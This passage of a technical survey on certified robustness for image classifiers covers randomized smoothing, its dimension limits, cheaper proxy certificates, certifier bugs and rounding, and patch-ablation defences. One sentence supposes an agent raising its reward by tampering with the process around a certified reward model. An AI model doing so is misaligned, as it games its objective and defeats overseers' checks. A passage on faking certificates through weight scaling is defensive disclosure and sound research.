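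The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. In the first three rows, each entry uses the best of three noise levels for that radius. DRT trains its base classifiers specially for smoothing. DiffSmooth (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines diffusion denoising with a second, local round of smoothing.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
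| Training on noisy images (2019) | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| DRT (2021) | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DiffSmooth (2023) | – | – | 53.0 | – | – |

Diffusion denoising helps most at small radii, where the noise is light enough for the model to recover the picture. At radius 3 it is ten points behind DRT. Its results at small radii have held up well. In the 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues, which fixed σ at 0.5 and excluded diffusion denoising, no method exceeded 58.9% at radius 0.5 or 50.1% at radius 1. The largest LipNeXt, the best deterministic network on ImageNet, certifies only 22.4% at radius 1, but it needs just one run of the network. The diffusion results took 10,000 runs of a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. Those results were measured on a sample of 1,000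 test images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### The dimension barrier

All of these radii are in ℓ2 distance. For an input with d numbers, an attacker who changes every number by e moves the input an ℓ2 distance of e√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, the square root of which is 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026, or 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

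Guaranteeing the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 on such a photograph would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Higher resolution does not increase the certified ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of a picture tolerate more noise, because the eye or the network can average neighbouring pixels. If each side of the image has four times as many pixels, averaging blocks of 16 cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and the ℓ2 radius can both be four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius does not change.

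Changing the kind of noise does not solve the problem of small ℓ∞ radii in high dimensions either. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for all base classifiers must have a standard deviation that grows at least in proportion to ε√d on 99% of the pixels. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in high enough dimensions the noise hides the image. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that for a large class of distributions with independent, identically distributed noise on each pixel, the largest ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. For ℓ∞, this rate is 1/√d, which Gaussian noise already achieves. With noise drawn uniformly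 from a box, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks faster, as 1/d.

The ℓ2 radius does not have this problem, although one published bound can suggest that it does. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a result that limits the ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times a second factor. For Gaussian noise and a nearly unanimous vote, that factor is roughly the typical length of the noise, σ√d. The √d terms cancel, so the limit is about 5σ in any dimension.

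These impossibility results assume that the defender knows only the vote. For example, one linear classifier might read a single pixel and another might weigh all pixels equally, each with its boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 1. Both give the same vote, but an ℓ∞ attacker has to change the single pixel by 1 to fool the first and can fool the second by changing every pixel by 1/388. A certificate that uses only the vote therefore has to use the smaller bound for both. A verifier that reads the weights can tell the two classifiers apart, so the impossibility results do not apply to it.

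*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states explicitly that the limit assumes a method uses only the probability of the correct class under noise. It mentions an algorithm that also uses other statistics of the base classifier and certifies larger radii, but runs about 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists two other possible ways around the limit: reducing the dimension of the input before smoothing, and sampling from two noise distributions instead of one. It also observes that researchers have studied the limit in theory much more than they have tried to overcome it.

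### Choosing the noise for each input

A small noise level σ caps the certified radius, while a large one destroys the details that distinguish the classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that a point's certified radius first grows with σ and then falls, reaching zero once the noise is so strong that the class loses its majority everywhere. The best σ differs from image to image, but choosing it separately for each one breaks the proof, since an attacker could change the input so that the defender chooses a different σ and holds a different vote.

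Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant within the certified ball, even if it varies elsewhere. To guarantee this, they treat the choice of σ as a classification problem and smooth that too. A first smoothed classifier, with a fixed noise level, picks σ from a short list and certifies that this choice stays the same within some radius. A second one classifies the image using the chosen σ and certifies the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two. The two chances of error add up, so each stage gets half of the permitted 0.1%. On CIFAR-10 this took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

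The table shows their results on ImageNet, again as certified accuracy in per cent. Multiscale, a method from 2024, tries the largest σ first and moves to a smaller one if certification fails.

| Method | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Diffusion denoising | 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
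| Multiscale | 0.5 or 1 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 0.5 or 1 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues' method beats Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 and loses to it at 2. A constant noise level of σ = 0.5 does better than their method at every radius up to 1.5, by as much as 4.4 points, and a constant σ of 1 does better at radius 2. But their single system covers the whole range, which matters to a defender who does not know in advance how strong the attacks will be.

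Noise can also differ between the pixels of one image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proves a certificate for this case. It divides the attacker's change to each pixel by that pixel's noise level, so changes to noisier pixels count for less and the certified region is a stretched ball. If the noise level σ is 1 on the background and 0.25 on the main object, a 99% vote certifies the prediction against changes up to length 2.33 when they are confined to the background, but only up to 0.58 when the attacker may change any pixel.

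### Why the average radius misleads

Researchers often compare smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius, which counts a wrong prediction as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right on a tenth of the images, and its votes are always unanimous, so its average radius with 100,000 samples is 0.38σ. Noise doesn't change its predictions, so σ can be raised to 10, which gives an average radius of 3.8.

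The average also rewards progress on images that are already easy. With σ = 0.5, raising the correct class's share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38 to an image's radius. Raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.13, although this change turns an uncertified image into a certified one. The 2024 experiments confirmed that existing training methods had raised the average while making classifiers less robust on hard images. By discarding hard images during training, the researchers reached the best average radius reported for CIFAR-10. The average also depends on the number of samples, since a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 3.2σ with 10,000 samples and 3.8σ with 100,000. The researchers suggest reporting how the correct class's share is distributed over the test images, which does not depend on the number of samples in this way.

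### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

The simplest way to save computation is to stop sampling once the answer is clear. In tests by Park and colleagues on CIFAR-10, two methods that do this averaged 5,883 and 7,281 runs per image instead of 10,000. Larger savings require weakening the guarantee.

One approach trains a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean image. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) did this without a formal guarantee on the predicted radius. RRISE, by Park and colleagues, adds a calibration step. On held-out images, it measures how far the second network's predicted vote share exceeds a lower bound from real sampling. It then picks a correction δ large enough to cover most of these errors and certifies each later image in a single run, with radius σΦ⁻¹(predicted share − δ). On four small-image datasets, certified accuracy at radius zero stayed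 within 0.84 points of ordinary sampling. After 50,000 to 100,000 images, the method has saved as much compute as the preparation used.

The main RRISE results allow a failure rate of 25%, so up to a quarter of images may receive a radius that is too large. The calibration also assumes that later images come from the same source as the held-out ones, and an image that an attacker has altered violates this assumption. The second network is also an ordinary network, so an attacker could try to fool it into predicting a high share.

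Lin and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by approximating the network with a linear function near the input. This gives an approximate distribution of the network's outputs under noise, and they sample from that distribution instead of running the network again. On ImageNet they report 67% certified accuracy at radius zero for a network trained without noise. With real sampling, the figure for such training was 0.4%. Their error analysis covers a later step of the approximation but not the linear step. The confidence bound therefore applies to the approximate vote, and the large accuracy gap suggests that the real vote can be very different.

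### ProxC: one run to certify

ProxC, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, handles altered images explicitly. It replaces the certificate with a proxy test that takes little compute. The test adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the top score is above a threshold λ, and the difficulty is in choosing λ.

The defender collects a few hundred unlabelled clean images and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. Images that receive a certificate cannot cause a false approval, because no allowed attack changes their label. The defender then picks the lowest λ at which the proxy rarely approves the remaining images. "Rarely" has to leave room for the attacker, who can make approval more likely by moving the input. The worst-case formula from the proof of smoothing gives the necessary allowance. To keep false approvals under attack below α, their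 rate on clean images must stay below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where r is the attacker's budget. With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, this is 2.7%. After a small correction for the size of the sample, 500 calibration images allow at most 12 false approvals. At r = 0.5 the limit is 0.4%, which allows one. At r = 0.75 it is 0.08%, and meeting it would take about 1,200 images even with no false approvals. The experiments used 200 to 500, and the standard version of ProxC has no results at that radius.

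On ImageNet at r = 0.14, certification with ProxC takes one run of the network instead of 1,950. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. ProxC approves 56.1% of the images, while full smoothing certifies 70.1%, and its certified accuracy is 48.5%, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. The gap in approvals is wider at r = 0.5, where ProxC approves 29.0% and full smoothing certifies 54.7%. A heavier calibration narrows the gap for a larger network. The defender can also run the full certificate whenever ProxC rejects an image, which restores the share of approvals but still needs 829 runs on average.

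ProxC gives up ordinary smoothing's guarantee for each individual input. Ordinary smoothing has at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate on any image. ProxC guarantees that, averaged over clean images, calibration sets and noise, at most 5% of inputs are approved after an attack has changed their label. Particular images, or whole classes, can have a much higher rate as long as others have lower rates. An unlucky calibration set can also push the average above 5%, as happened in one test, where it was 5.8%.

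The 5% is a share of all inputs, not of approved inputs. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, the guarantee allows up to almost 9% of the approvals to be false, and if it approves 29%, up to 17%. The measured rates of false approval were much lower, at 2.3% of all inputs for r = 0.14 and 0.3% for r = 0.5.

ProxC also requires the images, before any attack, to resemble the calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend it for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. Its guarantee does not cover attackers who can choose which images to submit, because they can concentrate on the kinds of image where the proxy fails most often.

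## Where a valid certificate fails to protect the system

A certificate proves a statement about one input, one set of changes to it (the perturbation set) and one mathematical function. Concluding that a system is safe requires four more assumptions, any of which can be false. The attacker must stay inside the perturbation set, and every input in that set must deserve the same label. The deployed program must compute the function in the proof, and the certified label must be what safety depends on.

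### Attackers outside the perturbation set

Most attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will accept a picture that is cropped or filmed from a television screen. Spammers make their images from scratch, so there is no original to measure distance from. Malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working.

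Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues showed in 2026 tests on commercial assistants that small changes can still be useful to an attacker. But attackers have other options, which are often easier. Certified accuracy describes test images drawn at random, while attackers may be able to choose which image they start from. Someone who wants to post a banned picture, and doesn't care which, can keep submitting unaltered ones until the filter misses one.

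A change that people would hardly notice can lie far outside the usual perturbation sets. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a one-pixel shift. Suppose the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half is white. Shifting the image one pixel to the right turns one white column black, which changes 96 numbers by 1 each. The ℓ2 distance is 9.8, almost 20 times the usual budget, and the ℓ∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the usual budget.

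### Certificates for rotation and other transformations

One response is to define the perturbation set by a transformation instead of a distance. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents a verifier fast enough to use during training, and the first verification of geometric robustness for an autonomous driving network. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise tool, Super-DeepG, which covers rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts. Its developers, Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

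When an image turns by an angle θ, each pixel of the new image corresponds to a point in the original that usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. Each new pixel value is therefore a function of the single number θ. Super-DeepG encloses this function between two straight lines,

Aθ + B ≤ pixel value at θ ≤ A′θ + B′,

and CROWN then carries these bounds through the network.

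To find the lower line, the tool computes the pixel's value at a few sample angles and picks the line that fits most closely while staying on or below every sample. The best line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise a slightly higher line would fit better, so the tool can try each sample in turn with a short formula. The true curve may still dip below the line between samples. To correct for this, the tool divides the range of angles into short pieces and measures the gap between curve and line at the middle of each piece. It then subtracts the most that the gap can change within half a piece, using a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the gap changes. If the gap changes by at most 0.2 per degree and each piece is 0.01 degrees wide, the tool subtracts 0.001. It then lowers the line by enough to cover the worst piece.

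An older tool, DeepG, computed similar lines with a general-purpose solver and a step-by-step search. Super-DeepG's formulas handle all pixels at once on a graphics processor. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, both tools certified 98 of 100 test images. Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 for DeepG, partly because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, with a network that classified 74 of the unrotated images correctly. On TinyImageNet, it certified 18 of 100 for rotations of up to 5 degrees, with a network not specially trained for rotation.

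Rotation is easier to certify than independent changes to every pixel because it has only one parameter. The verifier can split the range of angles into small intervals, as it did here with one-degree intervals, and prove each case separately. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so splitting the range of each in half would create 2^3,072 cases. Combining transformations reduces rotation's advantage. The test on shifts of up to one pixel in two directions already had 100 cases, and adding rotation in 20 intervals would make 2,000.

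Super-DeepG does not cover lighting. A uniform change in brightness and contrast replaces each pixel value v with av + b. This is linear in a and b, so apart from clipping at black and white, a verifier can treat it as an extra first layer. A shadow across half a road sign has no such simple formula. Geometric certificates also apply to images that software has rotated, and a photograph from a tilted camera will differ at least slightly from those.

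### When the true label changes inside the set

A perturbation set can also be too large. If it contains an image that people would label differently, a certificate guarantees that the network misclassifies that image. This failure is called excessive invariance. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change.

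There may be no radius that works. Suppose the nearest image with a different true label is at distance 2 from the original, and a harmless variant with the same label is at distance 3. Protecting the variant requires a radius of at least 3, which also covers the image at distance 2 and forces an error on it. A distance measure that always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would solve this. But finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program could use it to classify every image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

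Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. For each digit, they found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit's pixels towards it within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of those altered by hand.

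The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius. It gave the original label for 96% of the automatically altered images but agreed with the human labels for only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time, about the level of chance. The proof was correct, but the 87% did not measure how often the network would agree with people.

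For example, a network could first round every pixel to pure black or pure white. Because most pixels in these digits are already close to one or the other, rounding would remove almost any change of 0.4, including faint new strokes that people can read. The network's test accuracy would not drop, because the test set contains only clean digits.

Training for robustness seems to make excessive invariance worse. When images were altered within a limit of 0.3 and people labeled them differently as a result, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that limit never did. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

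For most photographs, today's certified radii are probably too small for this to matter much. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture took an ℓ2 change of 19, while the largest ImageNet radius reported above is 3. The risk is greater for small objects, because a small change can cover them completely. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 25/255, about three times the usual limit, can reliably fool people. However, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that standard attacks on CIFAR-10 also produce some invalid images, though its human study had only three participants.

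When an image is ambiguous, a verifier may also report a counterexample that an expert would not consider a mistake. If a sloppy 0 already looks like a 6, a network can reasonably switch its answer to 6 after a small change. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, examined counterexamples from the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN. They checked the results for one network per dataset by hand and found 79 such cases out of 695 for handwritten digits (11%) and 35 out of 615 for CIFAR-10 (6%).

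Their remedy is to let the prediction vary within a set of acceptable labels. They ran nine other digit classifiers on the original image and accepted any label that at least three of them chose. The verifier had to prove only that the prediction stayed within this set. On the network they had checked by hand, the share of unreasonable counterexamples fell to 3%, and the number of verified images rose from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000. The new certificate is weaker, since it may guarantee only that the prediction is 4 or 9, and it depends on the nine classifiers to identify ambiguous images.

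### Faults in the certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier for Lipschitz-based robustness and a machine-checked proof that its code is correct. It also reports three faults in the reference implementation of GloRo, a training method that adds an extra class to the network.

The most serious fault affected layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network is as easy to attack as before. But the reference program rescaled numbers incorrectly during its calculation, which made its estimate of the Lipschitz constant far too small. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.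 The researchers found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 certified images, out of 10,000 test images in total. Someone could use this fault to publish a vulnerable model that appears robust.

Another fault made the program certify, at any radius, any input whose class scores were all equal. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero, and an attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. In the remaining fault, rounding made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with very small weights.

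### Why an estimate from below inflates the radius

Even without these faults, the reference program's method was unsound. The certified radius is the margin divided by a multiple of the Lipschitz constant, so underestimating the constant overstates the radius. The program estimated the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix M by power iteration, which starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which M stretches the final vector. M stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below.

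Suppose M multiplies the first of two numbers by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is 3. Starting from (0.1, 1), one step gives the vector (0.9, 1) and an estimate of 2.14. A certificate based on this estimate would have a radius 40% too large. If the starting vector is (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 however many steps the method runs.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and takes the square root n times to undo the squaring. In the example, the bound is √10, or 3.16, before any step, 3.009 after one and 3.0001 after two. Stopping early is safe because it only makes the radius slightly too small.

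This reduces certified robustness very little. On a digit classifier trained for the purpose, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the reference program. But it used exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and it took hours on a CIFAR-10 network. Murray later ran the same iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, tracked the rounding error and added it to the bound, which cut the time for that network to 20 seconds.

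### Rounding in the deployed network

Tobler and colleagues acknowledged that the verified certifier still had a gap. Its proof applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds almost every result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls the exact version the "theoretical" network. A Lipschitz certificate could still hold if it is conservative enough to cover the rounding error.

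Murray tested this on three image classifiers. For ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, the search found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none at the standard radii. The results were different when Murray assumed that the attacker controls the weights. The attack adds a million to every value in the last hidden layer and cancels it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys some of the detail before the cancellation.

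The altered digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found an image within the radius that the network labelled differently. The same attack refuted 204 certificates for a network that classifies pictures of clothing and 370 for a CIFAR-10 network. The true counts may be higher, since the search may have missed some false certificates.

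No larger Lipschitz constant can fix this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. Murray therefore requires the margin to exceed

Lε + E,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin and E bounds the rounding error at the input and everywhere else in the perturbation set. The table shows the effect on certified accuracy in per cent. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten E.

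| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| Particle physics | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the task, because its input vectors are long compared with the radius and the bound on rounding grows with their length. A network of the same architecture for handwritten characters lost less than one point. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing on any dataset. It also handles only plain ReLU networks, so it does not cover LipNeXt, whose design works with 16-bit numbers.

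Rounding affects verifiers too. According to Murray, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both assume exact arithmetic. The problem is worse for cryptographic proofs that let a company show that a model is robust without revealing its weights. *Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) points out that these proofs use less precise arithmetic and that earlier protocols overlooked the resulting errors.

The 2026 verification competition changed its rules for the same reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside the permitted set, and both answers could count as correct. The input must now satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required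 condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use its answer to penalise a tool that reported a proof. This makes the scoring reproducible, although borderline cases can still come out differently on another machine because the organisers' run also involves rounding.

### When the label is not what matters

A certificate for a label protects a system only if the attacker has to change that label. Researchers often motivate their work with an attacker who puts subtle stickers on a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over takes less skill and always works. A certified sign classifier doesn't protect against a missing sign, which the car's designers must plan for anyway because some signs blow over in the wind.

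The certified output may also be only part of what the system needs. An aircraft must locate the runway, but Super-DeepG so far certifies only class labels; object detection is the planned next step. An agent might also raise its reward without attacking the certified reward model, by changing the process around the model.

Certification can make a system less safe if errors on ordinary inputs are the greater danger. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a sign classifier is worth having if it resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on unaltered signs. Current methods do increase mistakes on unaltered inputs, as the low accuracy of certified CIFAR-10 networks on unaltered images shows.

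## Leaving inputs out of the model or out of each vote

Stickers fall far outside the perturbation sets of most certificates. A 32-by-32-pixel sticker on a colour image covers 3,072 values, and changing each from 0 to 1 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 55, about 18 times the largest radius in the ImageNet results for smoothing. A designer can keep the changed data away from the network, or at least away from most of the votes that decide the label, instead of limiting how strongly the network reacts to it.

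### A certificate with no limit on the change

Divide an input into two parts, a and b, and suppose that the model f reads only a. Then

f(a, b′) = f(a, b) for every b′,

because the model receives the same data in both cases. The certified radius for changes to b is therefore infinite. This proof takes no computation and holds for every input. Rounding can't invalidate it either, since a deterministic program that receives the same numbers twice gives the same answer twice.

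The guarantee's one condition is that changing b must not change a. Suppose an online marketplace screens new listings for fraud with a model that does not read their text but does read a "quality score" that another program computes from the text. A fraudster can still gain by rewriting the text. Changing b can also change a through events in the outside world. A model that ignores prices but reads weekly sales will respond to a price cut, because the cut raises sales. Correlation between a and b does not by itself break the guarantee. Honest sellers may tend to have both careful wording and a long payment history, but rewriting a listing does not lengthen the history.

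Attackers may also start manipulating the features that remain. If a fraud model ignores wording, a fraudster might instead buy an account with a clean payment history. Dropping a feature therefore helps only if the remaining features are harder for attackers to change.

### When dropping a feature pays

Suppose that half of the listings are fraudulent and the model could use two features, the seller's payment history and the listing's wording. Payment history alone classifies 85% of listings correctly, and wording alone classifies 95% correctly. These rates are the same for honest and fraudulent listings, and the two features err independently. When they disagree, the wording is right more often, so without attacks the most accurate rule is to use the wording alone. But fraudsters can rewrite their listings to look honest, and this rule then accepts every rewritten listing.

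If a share t of the fraudsters rewrite their listings this way, the rule's accuracy is 95% − 47.5% × t. A rule that uses only the payment history stays at 85%, so leaving out the wording is more accurate once more than 21% of fraudsters rewrite their listings, or about one in ten of all listings.

A third rule rejects a listing if either feature looks fraudulent. Honest-looking wording is then not enough to get a listing accepted, so the rule still catches 85% of the fraudsters who rewrite their listings. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each rule.

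| Rule | No fraudsters rewrite | 10% rewrite | 50% rewrite | All rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the wording | 95.0 | 90.3 | 71.3 | 47.5 |
| Read only the payment history | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Reject if either looks fraudulent | 90.0 | 89.3 | 86.4 | 82.9 |

The third rule is the best of these when 12% to 70% of fraudsters rewrite, and dropping the wording is best when more than 70% do.

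The result also depends on how common fraud is. If only one listing in 100 is fraudulent, following the wording is more accurate than dropping it, even if every fraudster attacks. Dropping it would wrongly reject about ten more honest listings in every 100 and catch less than one more fraud. That is worth doing only if a missed fraud is at least about 12 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

### Votes that each see part of the input

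A designer usually can't permanently drop part of a picture, because the attacker may choose which part to change. But the designer can hide different parts in different copies and let a classifier vote on each copy. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proposed keeping k random pixels out of d and replacing the rest with a value that means "no information". To distinguish this value from black, they encoded each grey level s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and each missing pixel as (0, 0).

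If an attack changes ρ pixels, it can affect a vote only when at least one of them is among the k that remain visible. Otherwise the classifier receives exactly the same input as before, as it does when a feature is missing altogether. The share of votes that an attack can affect is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A class keeps its majority if its share of the votes is above 0.5 + Δ.

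A handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and Levine and Feizi kept 45 of them for each vote. An attacker who changes eight pixels can then affect about 38% of the votes, so the winning class needs about 88% for a certificate. The method certified more than half of the test digits against any change to eight pixels, and its accuracy on unaltered digits was about 97%. On ImageNet the median certificate was 16 pixels. A method from the same period that added random noise to pixels instead of removing them had medians of four pixels for digits and one for ImageNet.

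There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose 45 pixels from 784, so the defender has to estimate the vote from a sample. The certificate is therefore statistical, as it is with Gaussian smoothing.

The method works badly against patches, where the attacker replaces all the pixels in one small region. A 5-by-5-pixel patch changes 25 pixels, which gives a Δ of about 78%, so the winning class would need 128% of the votes. The formula is this pessimistic because it allows for 25 pixels scattered anywhere in the image, while the pixels of a patch are all next to one another.

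### Counting the votes a patch can touch

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, used this by showing the classifier one vertical band of the image at a time. For a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the bands are four pixels wide. One band starts at each column, and bands that reach the right edge continue from the left, so there are 32 votes.

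Suppose a five-pixel-wide patch covers columns 10 to 14. The band that starts at column 7 covers columns 7 to 10 and just touches the patch. The band that starts at column 14 is the last to touch it. The patch therefore affects the bands that start at columns 7 to 14, which makes eight. In general, a patch of width m touches

m + s − 1

bands of width s, wherever the patch is. At worst, each of the eight votes moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. A lead of more than 16 votes is therefore safe. If every band votes for one of two classes, the winner needs at least 25 of the 32 votes.

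The count does not depend on the patch's height, so the same certificate covers a strip five pixels wide that runs from the top of the image to the bottom. It does not cover a strip one pixel high that runs across the whole image, because that strip touches every band. It also does not cover two separate patches, which can touch 16 bands if they are far enough apart. A safe lead would then have to be more than 32 votes, and there are only 32 votes in total.

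With only 32 possible votes, the defender can count them all, so the certificate is exact. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, counting every vote instead of sampling bands raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%. Against a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the final version had a clean accuracy of 83.8% and a certified accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 47.8% and 30.3% for the previous best method, which was based on interval bounds. On ImageNet, against a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, column smoothing had a clean accuracy of only 44.6% and a certified accuracy of 13.9%, because a narrow band often shows too little of a photograph to identify its subject.

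Column smoothing gives no guarantee against an attacker who slightly changes every pixel, because the change reaches every vote. When Levine and Feizi tried such an attack, their classifier did somewhat worse than an undefended one.

### Small receptive fields

A network can also produce local votes in a single run. A feature is a number the network computes before its output, and its receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In most image classifiers, the late features depend on large parts of the image, so a patch can alter nearly all of them. If the designer keeps the receptive fields small, a patch can alter only the features near it.

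For example, if each feature depends on a square of 17 by 17 pixels and neighbouring squares start eight pixels apart, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 26 rows of 26 features. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels touches at most six features in each direction, or 36 of the 676. But unlike a vote, a feature can take a very large value and outweigh all the others. One defence, Clipped BagNet, therefore limits each feature's contribution. PatchGuard, from 2020, masks part of the feature grid before combining the rest.

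Small receptive fields lower accuracy because no feature can cover a whole object. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) puts the best clean accuracy of such defences on ImageNet at around 55%, compared with 80% to 90% for leading undefended models. PatchGuard also depends on a correct guess of the patch size. According to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), it gives no robustness against patches even slightly larger than that guess. Column smoothing loses its guarantee more gradually. If a CIFAR-10 patch is six pixels wide instead of five, it touches nine bands, and the required lead rises from more than 16 votes to more than 18.

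### Covering the patch with two masks

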